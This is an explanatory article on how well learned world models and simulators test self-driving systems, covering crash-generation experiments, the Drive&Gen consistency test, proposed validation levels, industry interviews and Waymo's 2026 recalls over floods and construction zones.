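World models learn what usually comes next in a video. They don't calculate how objects move, so nothing forces a van that passes behind a tree to come out on the other side. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) reviews 200 works on world models for driving, games and robotics. The faults it lists include objects that appear or vanish without cause, shapes that drift over long videos, and identical actions that lead to different results at different times.

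Such faults are hard to detect automatically, because most world models don't output each object's position. Of the 163 papers in the review that present a world model, only 6 offer a way to query the state of objects or physical quantities during the simulation. With the others, a tester can run a detector on the generated frames, but if it doesn't find the pedestrian, she may have vanished from the video, or the detector may have missed her as the system under test did. A person then has to watch the video to find out which happened.

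### Collisions that should happen

In most driving datasets, even the recordings that include a dangerous moment almost always end safely, so a model trained on them learns little about what happens when a driver fails to escape danger. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison call this survivorship bias, and they measured its effect in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026).

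The researchers took 100 dashcam videos of real accidents involving the camera car. They gave each model the path the car actually took and one frame from about 2, 1.5, 1 or 0.5 seconds before impact, but no information about how other road users would move. They then watched the generated videos and noted whether each one showed a collision.

With half a second left, Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes, and GEM, another world model, in 12. Most often, the generated car left the path it was given, for example by slowing down or stopping. In many other videos, the gap to the other vehicle never closed because both moved at the same speed or the scene froze. These two faults account for nearly two thirds of the scenes for each model. In the remaining misses, the other road user changed course or disappeared, as a van did in one of Vista's videos when it was about to hit the car.

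The safe endings in the training data may not explain every missing collision, because the most common fault was a failure to follow the given path, which Vista also shows in ordinary traffic. But ordinary drift can't explain most of the missing collisions. At the average rate that Oefinger and colleagues measured, Vista strays by about half a metre in half a second, which could turn a scrape into a near miss but wouldn't stop a car.

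#### A model trained on accidents

The researchers then trained their own model on nuScenes and a collection of accident videos. About 40% of the training clips showed a crash before the researchers repeated some clips to balance the manoeuvres. They also changed the training loss by adding to the basic weight of 1 in the parts of the image that contain other road users, because a cyclist or a distant car fills few pixels and would otherwise hardly affect the loss.

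This model generated a collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. The comparison somewhat favours it because it had trained on other videos from the same accident collection. Training one model twice, with and without the crash clips, would better isolate the clips' effect.

A model trained on thousands of crashes might also generate them in scenes that shouldn't lead to one. On 50 uneventful clips from the accident collection, the new model produced a collision in 8%, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model exceeded 1%. The 8% represents only four clips, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

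Even a low rate of false collisions matters, because real ones are so rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 generated clips should end in a collision. At the rates above, the model would show about 9 of them, along with about 100 false collisions if the false rate is 1% and about 800 if it is 8%. At least nine out of ten collisions shown would be false. Testers can still use such a model to find clips worth inspecting, but they can't use the share of clips that end in a collision to estimate the risk on the road.

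#### Trials with a pedestrian dummy

In six trials, the same researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, which crossed in front of the van. From each trial they took five moments before the dummy began to cross and five after. For each moment, a world model generated one video of the van driving on and one of it braking, and a fixed formula scored both for safety, progress and comfort. The human driver's choice counted as correct.

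| | Vista | Model trained on accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing, driving on scored higher | 100% | 90% |
| During the crossing, braking scored higher | 30% | 100% |

In one of Vista's videos, the dummy stayed at about the same distance although the van kept moving. With a simulator like this, a system that failed to brake for a pedestrian would often get a better score than one that braked. The new model's three errors were all needless braking at the last moment before the dummy moved. However, sixty moments from six slow drives are a small sample, and neighbouring moments resemble each other.

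Testers can prescribe how the other road users move instead of relying on what the model has learned about danger. When researchers did this with boxes marking each road user's future position, generated vehicles moved sideways about 96% as far as instructed, and generated pedestrians about 84%. A pedestrian who should step fully into the car's path may therefore stop a little short of it.

The new model has one front camera and takes 23 seconds to generate 25 frames, so long closed-loop tests with it would be slow.

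### Whether a driving model reacts as it would to real video

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Drive&Gen*, most of them at Waymo, tested generated video by its effect on a driving model. Their generator receives a road map, the boxes of all road users, the car's own movement, the weather and the position of the sun. It can therefore produce a synthetic copy of a recorded scene. The test then goes like this:

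1. The driving model plans ten paths from the real video and ten from the generated one. Its output varies from one run to the next, so the ten paths differ.

2. The tool measures the distance between the two groups:

   D = ½ × average distance from each real-video path to the nearest generated-video path + ½ × the same average in the other direction

3. It shuffles the 20 paths, splits them into two random groups of ten and calculates D again. It does this 1,000 times.

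4. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a larger D than the original split, the driving model has reacted differently to the two videos, and the scene fails.

Even if generated video had no effect on the driving model, 5% of scenes would fail by chance, so the best possible pass rate is about 95%. Of 5,000 scenes, 69.6% passed. When Wang, Yang and colleagues withheld the boxes that specify where other road users are, the pass rate fell to 55.3%. FVD, the usual measure of realism, improved slightly, from 39.9 to 39.0, even though the traffic was now in the wrong places.

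55.3% of scenes pass even when the generator has to guess where the traffic is, either because the other vehicles did not affect the plan or because ten paths per group reveal only large differences. The main result, 69.6%, is only about a third of the way from there to 95%. A pass is therefore weak evidence that any particular scene is faithful.

#### What generated rain does to the planner

Control over weather and light lets a tester change one condition at a time and measure how far, on average, the planned path ends up from the one the human driver took over the next 5 seconds. Generated rain raised this error by 1.8%, but replacing real video with generated video had already raised it by 14%. The effect of rain is therefore much smaller than the effect of the simulator itself, and comparing wet with dry works only if the generator adds the same error to both.

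Recorded drives gave a different result. The planner's error was 13% higher on the rainy drives than on all recorded drives together, perhaps because rainy traffic is harder for other reasons or because the generated rain is too mild. The advantage of a controlled test is clearer for darkness. Real night drives had a slightly lower error than average, which Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute to lighter traffic, but changing only the time of a generated scene from noon to midnight raised the error by 1.2%.

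The test provides little evidence about distant pedestrians. The videos last 1.7 seconds and measure 128 × 128 pixels. At that resolution, with a 50° field of view, a person 40 metres away would be about six pixels tall. If the driving model does not respond to that person in either video, its plans agree and the scene passes. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not assess physical realism or road safety.

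### Conditions for accepting a verdict

Engineers have long accepted simulators for safety work by checking them against physical measurements and approving them for a stated purpose. A related standard, Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when no part has broken, and treats conditions outside a system's stated limits as a source of risk. Oefinger and colleagues argue that these methods assume a simulator built from known physics. A world model learns its behaviour from recordings, mostly of human drivers, so nobody has checked how it responds to actions those drivers rarely took. They therefore propose five levels, each requiring the ones below it.

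| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks coherent |
| L1 | Different commands lead to correspondingly different videos |
| L2 | Within stated conditions and for a stated time, the simulated world reacts as the real one does, and the simulator detects and refuses inputs outside those limits |
| L3 | When a run fails at or beyond the limits, the developer can tell whether the simulator or the driving system caused it |
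| L4 | Within the limits, results in the simulator correlate with results in reality |

A verdict would count as evidence of safety only at L4. Vista and Epona both reach L1. The horizons of 1.6 and 3.2 seconds cover one part of L2, but they were measured by comparing the video with the command, not with a real car's movement. Oefinger and colleagues describe the levels as a first proposal and have not tested whether five levels are enough or correctly ordered.

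The accident experiment shows a difficulty at L2. The moments before a collision lie outside the stated conditions for a model trained on routine driving, so a simulator that keeps to those conditions would stop at the point the tester most wants to examine. Stopping is better than inventing a harmless ending, but it leaves the tester without a result. Adding accident videos to the training data widens the range of scenes the simulator can accept, though the developer still has to check its reactions in those scenes against real accidents.

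The choice of measure also matters for L4. Suppose a car fails 10 of 100 scenarios on a test track and 10 in the simulator, but none of the same ones. Both failure rates are 10% and the verdicts agree in 80 scenarios, yet the simulator has found none of the real failures. The developer should therefore report how many real failures the simulator missed and how many false failures it produced, as well as a correlation.

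### Comparisons with real vehicles

Few studies provide that kind of evidence. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* reports that 94% of the 235 studies include some measurement or validation. But they measure different things, such as whether the sensor data match, the driving system behaves the same way in simulation as in reality, the vehicle moves correctly, or the same runs end in a crash. Only 61 studies, about a quarter, cover more than one of these, and even those don't establish which discrepancy changes a verdict. An image can look wrong to a person without affecting the driving, or look right and still affect it.

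The review also cites studies in which failures found in simulation only partly carried over to the physical vehicle, and others in which two simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. Engineers therefore need to confirm a failure that appears in only one simulator before they redesign the car.

Some researchers use small model cars for such comparisons because they have real cameras and motors and are cheap to crash. The review warns that success on a small platform doesn't by itself show that results transfer to a full-size car. It also warns against treating an experiment as simply "real" or "simulated". For example, a real car on a test track may react to virtual pedestrians, which can provide good evidence about its brakes but poor evidence about its detector.

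### How companies use simulation results

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine experts from nine companies in Europe and Asia that develop or test automated driving. The interviewees judged a simulator by its purpose. One adequate for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception, which they considered particularly hard to simulate because of effects such as lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour.

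One interviewee pointed out that, even with better images, a simulator may test a different network from the one in the car. Engineers often have to convert and shrink a network before it can run on a car's computer, and the smaller version may behave differently or respond later. The companies therefore repeat the simulations after the conversion.

Almost all interviewees described testing that starts with software alone, adds real parts step by step up to a complete vehicle, and then moves to test tracks and public roads. None had an established method for deciding when the scenarios were realistic or complete enough. One described staged releases with mileage targets, others relied partly on experience, and two mentioned limits of time and equipment.

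The study relies on interviewees' accounts of company practice rather than direct observation, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine interviewees through existing contacts. None of the nine worked in the United States, so the study includes no insider accounts from the companies that run robotaxis there.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Recall filings give a partial view of one of those companies. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed but still drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit, as ABC7 News reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles. In its filing with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company described the defect as one where, on faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a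 flooded lane that may be impassable.

By this description, the car could detect the water and still respond wrongly. Its detector could have passed a test on its own, as could the detector in the Tempe crash. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to a letter from NHTSA. All affected vehicles had received this remedy by 20 April. These steps keep cars away from floods but don't change how a car responds to one, and the final remedy was still in development.

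The second recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. The Washington Times (2026) lists one such incident in the Phoenix area on 11 April and five on 19 April. It also lists seven vehicles that drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Transport Topics, in *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, reported no collisions or injuries and said Waymo had suspended freeway driving in May while it worked on the software.

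All 13 cases fell on three days. A systematic error is likely to cluster like this when a fleet's cars run much the same software, because a closure that misleads one car can mislead the next. The fleet could therefore have driven for weeks without an incident and still had the fault.

The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible causes joined by "and/or": the car gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many cases were planning errors and how many were perception errors. The version Waymo submitted on 2 July has the same wording.

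Neither defect description mentions simulation. Waymo may never have simulated floods and closures like these, which would mean its set of scenarios had a gap, or it may have simulated them and seen the car pass, which would mean the simulator gave false confidence. Waymo could check the simulator now by using its recordings to recreate the 13 cases and running the old software in them. If the simulator is accurate, the simulated cars should drive into the construction zones too.
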